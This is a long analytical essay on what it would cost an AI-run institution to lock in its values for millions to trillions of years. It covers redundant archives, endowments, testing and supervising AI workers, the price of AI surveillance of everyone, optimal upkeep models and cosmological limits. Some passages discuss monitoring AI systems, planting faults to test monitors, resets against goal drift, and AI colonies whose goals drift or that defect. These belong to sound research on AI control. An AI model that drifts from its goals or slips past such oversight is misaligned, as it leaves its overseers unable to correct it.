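Finnveden's archive keeps five copies of every bit at each of five sites, so protecting one petabyte of data takes 25 petabytes of storage. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked whether a civilisation that gave 24/25 of its storage to redundancy would be weaker than its competitors. Finnveden agreed that this would be a big handicap if the civilisation did it for every bit it produced or computed with, but protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources.

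The resources needed for upkeep probably depend on how much a civilisation uses for storage in total. If storage takes 5% of its resources, using 25 times as much storage for all its data would increase its total resource use by 120%, so the same resources would support less than half as much activity. If it protected only a millionth of its data this way, the resources it uses for storage would rise by 0.0024%.

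Storing the crucial files would cost almost nothing at current prices. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists its cheapest archive service at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $12,000 a year for a petabyte. Finnveden's 25 petabytes would cost about $300,000 a year, which is about 2.5 billionths of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion. A billion years of storage would cost about as much as the world now produces in two and a half years.

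Checking the data could cost more than keeping it. Rosenthal (2025), in *Archival Storage*, calculates that retrieving a petabyte from the same service would cost almost $50,000, or about four years of storage fees. Reading all 25 petabytes three times a year would therefore cost about $3.7 million. Most of that is a charge for sending data out of Amazon's network, which an institution with its own machines wouldn't pay.

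The budget of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, gives a more realistic figure for the cost of running a whole organisation. *Internet Archive's Storage* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports that the Archive holds 220 petabytes in at least two copies on $25 million to $30 million a year. That is about $125,000 per petabyte a year, ten times the Amazon price, but the budget also pays for collecting the pages, staff, buildings and lawyers. Even at this rate, 25 petabytes would cost about $3 million a year.

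### Replacing the machines

Operators replace hard disks about every five years, even when they still work, because new disks hold so much more that replacing the old ones saves money on space and power. At that rate, an archive would go through 200 million generations of disks in a billion years. Rosenthal says the data on a disk would stay readable for 25 years, and the manufacturer Seagate built drives designed to last that long but found that nobody would pay extra for them.

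In *Talk at FAST BoF* (2014), Rosenthal argues that long-lived media make sense only when storage density is growing very slowly. A civilisation that had stopped improving its technology would meet this condition, so its institutions could buy durable equipment and replace it less often than archives do today.

Repairs cost little compared with planned replacement. Brian Wilson of the storage company Backblaze, quoted by Rosenthal, estimated that if 2% of 30,000 drives fail, replacing the failed ones takes one employee about a month. Halving the failure rate would save perhaps $5,000 in wages, while the drives themselves cost $4 million. His advice was to "design for failure and buy the cheapest components you can". Replacing all the drives every five years would cost $800,000 a year.

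Some archives try to cover all future costs with an endowment, a sum paid at the start that earns interest. In 2010, Serge Goldstein of Princeton calculated that charging twice the initial cost would pay for storage forever. That works if each replacement costs half as much as the one before, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. More generally, if the yearly cost falls by a fraction k each year and the endowment earns interest at a rate r, the archive needs

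(1 + r) / (r + k)

years' worth of the initial annual cost. At 1% interest after inflation, this is 3.3 years if costs fall by 30% a year, 9.2 years if they fall by 10%, and 101 years if they stay constant. At Amazon's price, 25 petabytes would then need an endowment of about $30 million.

In *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage*, Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) used a more detailed model that follows data for 100 years as it moves between storage media. They took interest rates from 20 years of inflation-protected US government bonds. When storage prices fell by 25% a year, raising the endowment by only about 10% took the archive from certain failure to certain survival. When prices fell slowly, the archive needed far more money, and the amount was much harder to predict. They call the model a prototype that nobody has checked against real data. In his 2014 talk, Rosenthal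 put the endowment for three disk copies at about $1,000 per terabyte at 2012 prices. That figure doubled if storage prices fell by only 10% a year.

Slow progress in storage now looks more likely than the 30% to 40% a year of earlier decades. Rosenthal (2026) reports in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* that hard disk density has grown by only about 11% a year since around 2010, although a new recording method may speed this up. Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* criticises endowment plans that assume costs will fall forever, because exponential growth in storage capacity must eventually level off.

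Prices can also jump. *Niall’s virtual diary archives* (Niall, 2026), which has compared prices annually since 2012, found that hard disks and solid-state drives both more than doubled in price in a year because of spending on AI. Slashdot's *AI Hard Drive Shortage Makes Archiving the Internet Harder* reports archivists' complaints that some drives the Internet Archive favours are hard to find. In the 2012 model, a one-year doubling of prices did the most damage when prices were otherwise falling slowly and the old disks were due for replacement. A shortage like this affects every site that buys from the same market, so it is also a possible common-cause failure.

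No endowment would be safe for a billion years, because storage prices will stop falling and nobody can guarantee interest for that long. In an economy that had stopped growing, interest rates might be close to zero, and the endowment required would have no limit. A locked-in institution would have to pay for storage out of its yearly income, as governments pay for armies, so its upkeep would include keeping control of an economy.

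### Testing and supervising AI systems

In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites this price and says the chips together probably match or exceed a human brain's computing power. At that rate, the institution could cheaply have a panel of 25 stored minds decide its most important questions by majority vote. Running the panel around the clock would cost $6,000 a day, or $2.2 million a year.

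Thorough tests of a new AI system would cost more, but the institution could spread the expense over many copies. Ten thousand one-hour interviews, each with an AI tester, would take 20,000 hours of computing and cost $200,000. Five years in simulated surroundings would add about $440,000. If the institution then made a million copies, the tests would cost about 64 cents per copy.

Testing one copy in place of all of them works only while the copies are identical. Once they have learned different things, the results for one are weaker evidence about the rest, and giving the full $640,000 examination to a billion workers would cost more than five times present world output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when there are grounds for suspicion. If every system took a $10 test, 1% went on to a $1,000 test and 1% of those had the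 full examination, the average cost would be $84 per system.

Routine supervision would probably be the largest regular cost inside the institution. Suppose computing for AI workers takes half of all output, and each worker has a supervisor that spends a tenth as long on the same task. Supervision would then cost 5% of output, however rich the institution became. Running every task on three machines and taking the majority answer would cost another 100% of output, which is impossible without cutting other activity. As with storage, the institution could use this method only for its most important work.

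Another, less visible cost is using less efficient AI because it is easier to trust. If a trustworthy system did half as much work per dollar as the best alternative, this cost would far exceed the 5% for supervision. Nobody has estimated it for AGI, since nobody has solved the alignment problem.

### Watching everyone else

A dominant institution could assign a human-level AI system to watch each person at all times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would take only a small fraction of productive capacity, but the prices they cite are too high for that. At $10 an hour, watching eight billion people all year would cost about $700 trillion, nearly six times world output.

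Rental prices in 2026 give similar results. Hostinger's *GPU noma pēc pieprasījuma*, a Latvian price list, lists exclusive use of one Nvidia B200, a newer chip, at €6.08 an hour. According to Nvidia's specifications, one B200 does roughly as many calculations per second as eight A100s. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists eight RTX PRO 6000 chips at $24 an hour. Eight of these chips are faster than eight A100s, so each person might need fewer than eight.

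| Hardware for each person | Price per hour | Cost for eight billion people, per year | Multiple of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10 | $700 trillion | about 6 |
| One B200, 2026 | €6.08 | €430 trillion | about 4 |
| Eight RTX PRO 6000s, 2026 | $24 | $1,700 trillion | about 14 |
| One RTX PRO 6000, 2026 | $3 | $210 trillion | slightly under 2 |

The hardware for this doesn't exist either. Eight billion B200s would use about 8 terawatts of electricity, roughly twice what the world now generates, though computers still use far more energy per calculation than the physical minimum.

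The claim that surveillance would be affordable therefore depends on cheaper computing and a larger economy. Watching everyone constantly would take 1% of present world output if it cost about $150 a year per person, or 1.7 cents an hour, which is nearly 600 times less than in 2022. The three writers say the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so a 600-fold drop would take between 11 and 36 years. If the economy also grew tenfold, the price would have to fall by a factor of only about 60.

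But prices have risen recently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the rent for a B200 had risen 120% since January 2026, and that even six-year-old A100s had become more expensive. These increases reflect strong demand more than the cost of making chips. A world government that built its own chips wouldn't pay a rental company's profit, but it would still have to take those chips from other uses.

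Cheaper methods could bring the cost down much sooner. If a simple program watched everyone and passed one hour in a thousand to a human-level system, that system would cost about $700 billion a year at the 2022 price, or 0.6% of world output, plus the cost of the simple program. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and about twice as many informants. One AI watcher for every 180 people in the world, running day and night at $10 an hour, would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. But even with the Stasi, the East German state collapsed within months in 1989 and 1990.

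Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a dominant institution would need much less surveillance than one watcher per person. Anyone trying to match its army would need so many weapons and factories that the institution would notice them without spying on individuals. Its scattered copies would protect it from any attack that wasn't worldwide. It would no longer need to stop people from leaving for space once it had claimed everything they could reach. It would have little reason to control ideas unless certain arguments could corrupt its AI systems or a new technology could threaten it.

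Guarding against weapons that an individual could build at home would be the expensive exception. The three writers accept that this might require extensive surveillance, but they point out that any civilisation that wanted to avoid destruction would have to pay for it. Lock-in then looks cheaper, because only the additional cost of preserving particular values counts against it, but the total cost and the loss of privacy stay the same.

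### Forgone growth and moral correction

An institution that halted philosophical, technological and social change to prevent drift would avoid most of the cost of updating and retesting its AI systems, but it would lose any benefits those changes would have brought.

If growth would eventually have made the economy a million times larger, stopping it now would forgo 99.9999% of possible output in every later year. This would be by far the largest cost of upkeep. Slowing growth would lose far less, if all future years matter equally. The economy would take about 700 years to grow a million times larger at 2% a year, and about 1,400 years at 1%. The extra 700 years are less than a millionth of a billion-year future. An institution could therefore spend centuries carefully testing each new technology and lose little output overall, as long as it eventually adopted them.

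Complete stagnation could also shorten the institution's life, since it might never develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

The harm from moral mistakes is harder to estimate because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a future guided by the right values is worth 100 and one guided by mistaken values is worth 10. If the founders have an even chance of being right, locking in their views today is worth 55 on average. If 1,000 years of reflection would raise their chance of being right to 75%, the average rises to 77.5. Waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of losing everything in the meantime exceeds 29%, or about 1 in 2,900 a year.

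The three writers think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would cost more to run than a total freeze, because the guards would have to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. But it would avoid most of the loss in the example above. Founders who feel certain of their values won't see that as a loss, so they might choose the total freeze even if it is the worst option for everyone else.

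MacAskill thinks such reflection might take thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves, but only months if they relied on AI advisers. How long values must stay open to correction therefore depends partly on how far people can trust those advisers, which depends on testing and supervision.

### How much a rational institution would spend

A simple model can show how the best amount of upkeep depends on patience. Suppose an institution faces a hazard of 1% a year if it spends nothing, and each 1% of output that it spends on upkeep divides the hazard by e, or about 2.7. If it spends a share x of its output, the hazard is

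h(x) = 0.01 e^(−100x)

Each year that the institution survives, it enjoys the remaining share, 1 − x. If it also discounts the future at a rate ρ, meaning that it values each year slightly less than the one before, the total value of its future is

V = (1 − x) / (ρ + h(x))

More upkeep reduces the top of this fraction, but it also reduces the hazard at the bottom. With 1% discounting, V is greatest when the institution spends about 4.5% of output on upkeep. Its hazard is then about 1 in 9,400 a year, so it lasts about 9,400 years on average. Spending one more percentage point would extend this to about 26,000 years, but at that discount rate, such distant years are worth practically nothing today.

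Without discounting, the formula would set no limit on how long it is worth waiting, so the last row of the table counts value over only a billion years.

| How the institution values the future | Best share of output for upkeep | Hazard per year | Average life at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts by 1% a year | 4.5% | 1 in 9,400 | 9,400 years |
| Discounts by 0.1% a year | 6.8% | 1 in 92,000 | 92,000 years |
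| Discounts by 1 in a million a year | 13.7% | 1 in 85 million | 85 million years |
| No discounting, billion-year horizon | 20% | 2.5 in 100 billion | 40 billion years |

The patient institution in the last row spends about four times as much as the impatient one in the first, and lasts about four million times as long. It has about a 97.5% chance of surviving the full billion years. If upkeep worked this well, whether a lock-in was short or very long would depend much more on what its rulers wanted than on what they could afford.

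These results depend mostly on the assumption that each additional 1% of output spent on upkeep divides the hazard by e. If the same reduction required 10% of output, the impatient institution would spend about 20% of its output and last only 700 years. The patient one would spend 90% and last only about 800,000 years on average.

Diminishing returns would be even worse. Rosenthal says that once an archive's risk of losing data is low, reducing it further "gets exponentially more expensive". He concludes that the Internet Archive should accept some losses, because preventing them takes money away from collecting more pages. Suppose this held for a whole institution, so that spending 1% of output gave a hazard of 1% a year and each doubling of spending only halved it. The impatient institution would then spend 9% of output and last about 900 years, while the patient one would spend half its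 output and last 5,000 years.

Rosenthal's claim and Finnveden's calculation, in which each additional site makes the archive last a thousand times longer, can both be right because extra copies are a cheap defence only against independent accidents. The institution has to find and remove shared causes of failure one by one, and those that remain are likely to be harder to find. It would probably get the large, cheap reductions in risk first and face higher costs later.

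If shared failures added a fixed 1 in a million a year to the hazard, no amount of ordinary upkeep could extend the average life beyond a million years. In the formula, this floor has the same effect as discounting by 1 in a million a year, so the patient institution would spend 13.7% of output instead of 20%. Raising its spending back to 20% would lengthen its average life by only about 1%. It would do better to pay people to look for the shared causes, though nobody can say in advance what finding them would cost.

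That hazard floor would matter little to an impatient institution. With 1% discounting, it already accepts a hazard about a hundred times higher, so something other than the rare shared failure would end it.

Economic growth could make upkeep much more affordable if its cost were fixed in dollars. If a sum equal to 1% of today's output always bought the same reduction in hazard, an economy 100 times larger would need to spend only about 0.25% of its output on upkeep to reach the billion-year optimum, even without a change in technology. A fixed cost is realistic for storing the founding record, but not for supervision, which costs more as the amount of work to supervise grows. New technology can also create new dangers, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

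### Who would be willing to pay

The reader who asked about redundancy also wondered whether a world government might accept some risk of value drift in exchange for ten times as much useful storage in the meantime. Finnveden replied that the government would be extremely rich either way. If its values were satiable, meaning that extra resources mattered less and less to it, it would gladly give up some resources to prevent a disaster. A government that wanted only a comfortable life for everyone on Earth could cover 20% upkeep with resources it barely needed.

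To a government with insatiable values, each additional galaxy is worth as much as the last. Finnveden expected such a government to care just as much about drift, because most resources are in space and would take thousands or millions of years to reach. If its values changed before it reached them, it would lose far more than it had saved on upkeep.

He made exceptions for governments that care less about later years, or that don't much mind the most likely kinds of drift. The first could matter, because the model's impatient institution pays for safety only up to a life of about 9,400 years. Rulers who care mainly about their own lifetimes might stop even earlier, unless they expected to live very long.

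Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider disagreement between powerful groups a significantly larger obstacle than economic cost. They speculate that countries that don't trust one another could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Later leaders would be unable to break the agreement, and their countries would have to keep paying for the system's upkeep even if they no longer wanted it.

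Committing in stages could make it easier to begin. MacAskill suggests a one-month pause in AI development that could be extended. He thinks this is much more feasible than a ban lasting decades, partly because the leading country might manage it alone without losing its lead. A reader, OscarD, warned that people who want fast progress may see even a short pause as the first step towards an indefinite one. If so, stages would do little to reduce political opposition, because these people would oppose the first month as strongly as the whole.

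### Upkeep as a handicap

An institution can't invest what it spends on upkeep, so it grows more slowly than rivals without that expense. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each would grow by 2% a year if it reinvested everything. If one spends 20% on upkeep and the other spends nothing, the first grows by 1.6% a year and owns 1% of their combined wealth after about 1,150 years. If it spends 4.5%, the same decline takes about 5,100 years. If its only extra cost is the 25-petabyte archive, at 2.5 billionths of world output, the decline takes about 90 billion years.

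These figures assume that the rival can skip upkeep without harm. If random errors tend to split civilisations that neglect upkeep into factions, as Finnveden suggested, both sides would need error correction, backups and some supervision just to stay strong. The locked-in civilisation would then be handicapped only by the extra resources it uses to protect its particular values.

Strict upkeep also includes resets that throw away useful experience, a ban on more capable AI systems, and a refusal to study dangerous ideas. A rival that skipped these measures might gain a good deal. A dominant institution could accept the handicap because nobody could overtake it, but it would have to become dominant first. If the handicap is large, groups that adopt strict upkeep early are less likely to become dominant, and the eventual winner may be one that cared little about preserving its values.

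### Finding the price of safety

The most useful missing information is how much it costs to make an institution ten times safer, and whether the next tenfold improvement costs about the same or several times as much. In the model, these costs determine whether a patient institution lasts for billions of years or only a few thousand.

Archives could help answer this by reporting what they spend on copies, audits and staff, and how much data they lose. AI companies could do the same for supervision by planting known faults in the systems they monitor, doubling the computing used for monitoring, and measuring how many more faults the monitors catch. If each doubling cut missed faults by a larger factor than the one before, the optimistic model would look more plausible. If each doubling only halved them, the cost of a very long lock-in would soon exceed everything the institution produced.

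Researchers could also measure how much forgetting harms the work of AI agents. They could give two groups of agents the same long project, reset one group every day, let the other keep learning, and compare the quality of their work and how far their goals moved. An institution with rivals could use frequent resets as upkeep only if the loss of quality were small, while a dominant institution could use them even if the loss were large.

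## How long "indefinitely" could be

Even if good upkeep kept an institution's records, AI systems and finances from ever failing, an event outside its control could still destroy it. Asteroids would threaten it from its first day, while the Sun will not make Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions of years.

### Natural disasters on Earth

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. An institution that faced all of that risk would have a 1 in a million chance of ending each year and would last a million years on average. To last a billion years on average, it would need an annual risk 1,000 times lower. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, it would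 need an annual risk 100,000 times lower than 1 in a million.

The three writers think a prepared AI civilisation would face much less risk than humans do now, because its machines could run through years without sunlight and are immune to natural pandemics. But the institution could survive a plague that killed every human.

The nearest digital equivalent of a natural plague would be a faulty program that began to copy itself by accident. Biological viruses evolve because organisms make mistakes when they copy genetic material, and error correction would remove almost all such mistakes from software. AI systems would still diverge as they worked on different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that frequent resets would reduce this variation and that inspectors would notice a spreading bug.

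Very large asteroids are harder to deal with. The one that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit Earth in the last 100 million years. If one like it arrives every 100 million years, the institution will face about ten in a billion years. It would need a 99.9% chance of surviving each one to keep the total risk near 1%. Much larger objects, which are far rarer, could melt the planet's surface. Future technology could probably detect and deflect them, but if deflection failed, only copies away from Earth would survive.

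The three writers conclude that an AI civilisation could last at least millions of years. They don't calculate how much each precaution would lower Ord's figure, so their argument makes a 100,000-fold reduction plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Leaving Earth

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes roughly 500 million years from now as the earliest date Earth might become uninhabitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that all eukaryotes, the group that includes every plant and animal, will die out in one to two billion years, and that the Sun will swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. Machines might keep running after the plants and animals are gone, but they couldn't survive the loss of the planet without engineering on the scale of the solar system.

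An institution that aimed only to survive wouldn't have to spread far through space. Tarsney finds it quite implausible that a civilisation could last 500 million years and then die out because it had never settled Mars or the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. It could later move to a few nearby solar systems, close enough to exchange messages within years.

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away. At Voyager 1's speed, about 0.006% of the speed of light, the journey would take about 74,000 years. At 10% of the speed of light, which Tarsney assumes for future spacecraft, it would take 42 years. Even the slower journey would use only a tiny part of the time available, though the equipment would have to survive it.

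This deadline matters most to an institution that plans to prevent drift by halting all technological change. To outlast the planet, it would have to let its engineers develop the technology to leave, and accept the risk of drift in the meantime.

### Alien civilisations and isolated galaxies

An institution that controls every rival on Earth could still meet an alien civilisation that is already stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the best models they know of predict no sighting of another civilisation for billions of years, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Hanson estimates roughly a billion years, and so concludes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever just isn't at issue here".

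Contact with another civilisation might not end the lock-in. If defenders have a large enough advantage in space, each civilisation could keep the territory it already holds. If attackers can invade or destroy settled systems, the outcome is hard to predict, and the institution can't prepare by studying an opponent it has never seen.

The threat from outsiders would not last forever, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord predicts that in about 150 billion years, travellers will be able to reach only the nearest few dozen galaxies. An institution that controlled all of these by then would never meet outsiders again.

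*Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, describes how the rest of the universe would fade from view if a constant energy of empty space, called the cosmological constant, drives the expansion. About every 150 billion years, expansion would stretch the light from everything outside the local supercluster of galaxies by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, even the shortest gamma rays from outside would have wavelengths longer than the observable universe is wide.

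The total risk from distant aliens is therefore finite, unlike the risk from a constant hazard that never ends. The chance of reaching the isolated era without meeting any aliens depends on how common they are. If the risk is steady until then, the chance is about 1 in 3 million for an average wait of 10 billion years before contact, about 22% for 100 billion years, and about 86% for a trillion years.

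Nobody knows which of these is closest. Tarsney cites an analysis by Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so an encounter with aliens over 150 billion years could be nearly certain, or there could be none within reach.

### Estimates for millions and trillions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident that stability could last a trillion years than that it could last millions. Even leaving aliens aside, they think trillion-year stability is only more likely than not to be possible, and they give 20% as a fairly robust minimum for that probability.

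The three writers' main reason for caution about the longer period, apart from aliens and space travel, is that physics may hold surprises. A trillion years is about 70 times the present age of the universe, and people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. The writers know of no event in standard cosmology that would disrupt the whole universe within that time. One speculative possibility is a "Big Rip", in which expansion eventually tears everything apart.

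The best evidence that physics is stable covers a much shorter period. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, describes a natural nuclear reactor that operated about two billion years ago in what is now a uranium mine at Oklo in Gabon. The ore's samarium isotope proportions, which depend on a delicate balance between nuclear and electrical forces, imply that the strengths of those forces have changed by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. At that rate, the forces would change by only a few parts in a million over a trillion years.

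Sudden changes are harder to rule out than gradual ones. By the statistical rule that limits tests of shared failures, 14 billion years without a universe-wide disaster would show only that such disasters happen less often than about once every 4.6 billion years. It may not show even that, because such a disaster would leave nobody to observe it.

The future of the expansion is also uncertain. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that the nature of dark energy, which probably drives the acceleration, is still unknown and that its effects might change with time. Cosmologists have proposed many incompatible models, and in most of them life eventually dies out. The timing matters for a trillion-year institution, since a model in which life ends after 10²⁰ years would pose no problem.

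### Colonies too far apart to repair one another

Spreading into space protects an institution from disasters on any one planet but makes repairs slower. Suppose it keeps three copies of its records in solar systems 10 light years apart, and each system loses its copy once in a million years on average. News of a loss takes 10 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at 10% of the speed of light takes another 100 years to deliver a replacement. If the losses are independent, the institution will lose all three copies about once in 28 trillion years.

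If the systems are 100,000 light years apart, on opposite sides of the galaxy, a replacement takes 1.1 million years to arrive. The other copies will probably have failed by then. The records last only about 3 million years on average, compared with 1.8 million without repairs.

Distance also makes drift harder to correct. The institution's central judges could answer a question from 10 light years away in about 20 years, but one from across the galaxy would take about 200,000 years, so distant regions would need their own judges and inspectors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't think this prevents lock-in, because colonies with stable values could all stay true to the original without communicating. But each colony would then need to be extremely stable by itself.

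Suppose there are ten billion isolated colonies, and each has a 1% chance of drifting in a billion years. About 100 million of them will drift, and the first will probably do so within a few decades of settlement. Each colony's risk over the billion years would have to be below 1 in a trillion for there to be a 99% chance that none drifts.

Whether this ends the lock-in depends on what the founders wanted to preserve. Losing 1% of the colonies would hardly matter if they wanted most of the galaxy to live by certain values, but even one lost colony could defeat their purpose if they wanted to ensure that nobody ever created a particular kind of suffering.

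A single defecting colony can also threaten the others if attack is easier than defence, or if unclaimed space remains. It could settle that space, grow for millions of years and return with an advantage, and its neighbours might not learn that it had changed until its ships arrived. If the other colonies had already claimed everything within reach and could defend it, the defector would be confined to its own system.

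These figures also assume that the colonies drift independently. If all ten billion share a flaw with a 1% chance of changing every colony's goals at about the same time, the expected number of losses is still 100 million, but there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all of them. Isolation might then prevent the first colony to discover the flaw from warning the rest.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the founders agree in advance on an algorithm for settling differences between colonies. Two branches of the institution that meet after a long separation may have developed different procedures for pursuing the same goals. Each would have kept a perfect copy of the algorithm, so they could apply it instead of fighting.

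This should work well when the branches still share their original goals and disagree only about how to achieve them. A branch whose goals have changed may not want to obey the algorithm, even if its copy is perfect. The unchanged branches would then need enough power to enforce the result.

Spreading out might also lock in diversity. The three writers count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send colonists in different directions and coordinating them becomes permanently impossible. A founder who wanted the same values everywhere would therefore have to secure them before the colonists left.

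### The least energy that upkeep can use

Physics sets a minimum price for correcting errors. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that a computer could in principle perform logical operations without using up energy, but that deleting information has an unavoidable cost. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases heat of at least

E = k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it has one known value, and the lost information has to leave the machine as heat.

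Rewriting a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Finnveden's archive of 25 petabytes contains 2 × 10¹⁷ bits, so rewriting it once a day would take at least 0.0006 joules a day. Over a billion years, that minimum adds up to about 60 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in two days.

Existing machines use far more energy. An archive of that size fills about a thousand large hard disks, and if each draws 6 watts, together they use 60 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. Almost all the energy used for upkeep in practice is therefore due to the machines, and better engineering could in principle reduce it by a factor of about a trillion.

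An ideal machine could use even less energy. Nearly all the bits are correct on any given day, so it would have to erase only the information about which ones had flipped. At the error rate Finnveden assumed, this would take about a tenth of a joule over the whole billion years. The energy needed could never reach zero, because new errors would keep occurring and removing them always releases some heat.

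### The end of stars, matter and usable energy

In 1979, Dyson estimated how long stars and matter would last in a universe that expands forever. The table gives some of his results.

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The longest-lived stars burn out and cool | 10¹⁴ |
| Close encounters between stars tear planets away | 10¹⁵ |
| Most stars escape from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates | 10⁶⁴ |
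| Solid matter flows like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ |
| Ordinary matter turns into iron | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Ordinary matter collapses into black holes | 10 to the power of 10²⁶ |

An institution that lasted a trillion years would exist for only 1% of the time before the last stars go out. The later limits matter only for claims about eternity, or for an institution that stored enough fuel to outlive the stars.

Solid matter eventually flows because of quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The average wait is approximately

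T = T₀ exp(S)

where T₀ is the time the atom takes to vibrate once and S depends on its mass and on the height and thickness of the barrier. For an iron atom in a cold solid, S is about 200, which gives a wait of about 10⁶⁵ years. Over much longer periods, every rock would flow into a sphere under its own gravity, and any pattern stored in the positions of its atoms would disappear. An institution could still keep such a record by copying it before the atoms moved, provided it had energy and stable matter.

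Dyson assumed that protons, which make up much of ordinary matter, never decay. He called the question of whether they do the most serious uncertainty about the universe's ultimate fate, because if they decay, all matter must eventually dissolve into radiation. Experiments have not settled the question. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (2024) notes that physicists have only a lower limit for the proton's lifetime.

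Dyson also thought that a small black hole forming inside a dead star would soon swallow the rest of it. *The Gravitational Demise of Cold Degenerate Stars* finds that almost all such black holes would be small enough to evaporate first, so the star would slowly waste away. The 2024 paper argues that dead stars would also lose mass because their gravity creates pairs of particles. It calculates that this process would destroy white dwarfs in a finite time even if protons are stable. Earlier work had suggested that they might last as long as 10¹¹⁰⁰ years in that case.

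Dyson also asked whether life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He supposed that a mind could run on any suitable hardware and would think more slowly as it cooled. At temperature T, its speed of thought would be proportional to T and its rate of energy use to T². It could save more energy by hibernating, staying awake for a fraction of the time that was also proportional to T. Its total thought would then be proportional to the integral of T² over time, and its total energy use to the integral of T³.

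If the temperature falls in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is time, these integrals become

thought ∝ ∫ t^(−0.8) dt, which grows without limit

energy ∝ ∫ t^(−1.2) dt, which stays finite

The mind could therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of fuel, by thinking ever more slowly and sleeping ever longer.

Two decades later, astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe. Acceleration fills space with faint radiation at a constant temperature, which they put at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A mind can't cool below that without using energy for refrigeration, so each thought requires a minimum amount of energy. The acceleration also limits how much energy any civilisation can ever reach.

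They expect the plan to fail even without acceleration. By their calculations, a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy and matter in any expanding universe. Its memory would be finite, so it would have to erase old information to learn anything new, and erasing takes energy. Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks, with nobody to repair it if everyone is asleep. An institution could keep some staff awake, but they would use energy during the years when it had hoped to use none.

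*The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson's 2004 acknowledgement that his scenario doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes a partial reply by John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik. If the universe expands even slightly unevenly, gravitational tides create temperature differences that could power a computer for an arbitrarily long time. But the paper describes life's distant prospects as more desperate in a universe with dark energy.

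Even the pessimistic answer leaves an enormous amount of time for lock-in. Krauss and Starkman say that their limits apply only after more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years and may be of more philosophical than practical interest. At the minimum temperature, the energy in the Sun's mass would be enough for about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures. That would allow Finnveden's archive to be rewritten every day for about 10⁸⁰ years, if the archive's matter lasts that long.

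### When outside events erase early differences

Physics would permit a very long lock-in, but other events could end its influence much sooner. Tarsney studies attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it stays there. Such an attempt can stop making a difference because something later destroys the better state, or because something would have brought that state about without the attempt. For example, if democracy would have spread everywhere within 10,000 years anyway, founding a permanent democratic world government today makes a difference for only 10,000 years.

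Tarsney assumes that such erasing events arrive at a constant average rate r, so the chance that an early difference still matters after t years is exp(−rt). This has the same form as survival under a constant hazard. The expected value of the attempt is

EV = p ∫ v(t) exp(−rt) dt

where p is the amount by which the attempt raises the probability of the better state and v(t) is how much better the world is per year in that state. If civilisation stays on Earth and stops growing, v is constant, and the integral over a long future is about v/r. A difference then counts for roughly 1/r years, even if civilisation itself lasts far longer.

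He applies this to a choice between two ways of spending a million dollars. One funds a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces the risk that humanity dies out within 1,000 years. To estimate p cautiously, he supposes that if all of humanity spent those 1,000 years working only on reducing this risk, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

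The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the health programme. In the version with space settlement, colonists spread at 10% of the speed of light and v grows with the number of stars they reach.

| Rate of erasing events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | 99% of that value arrives within | Value if humanity settles space | 99% of that value arrives within |
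|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 46,000 years | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
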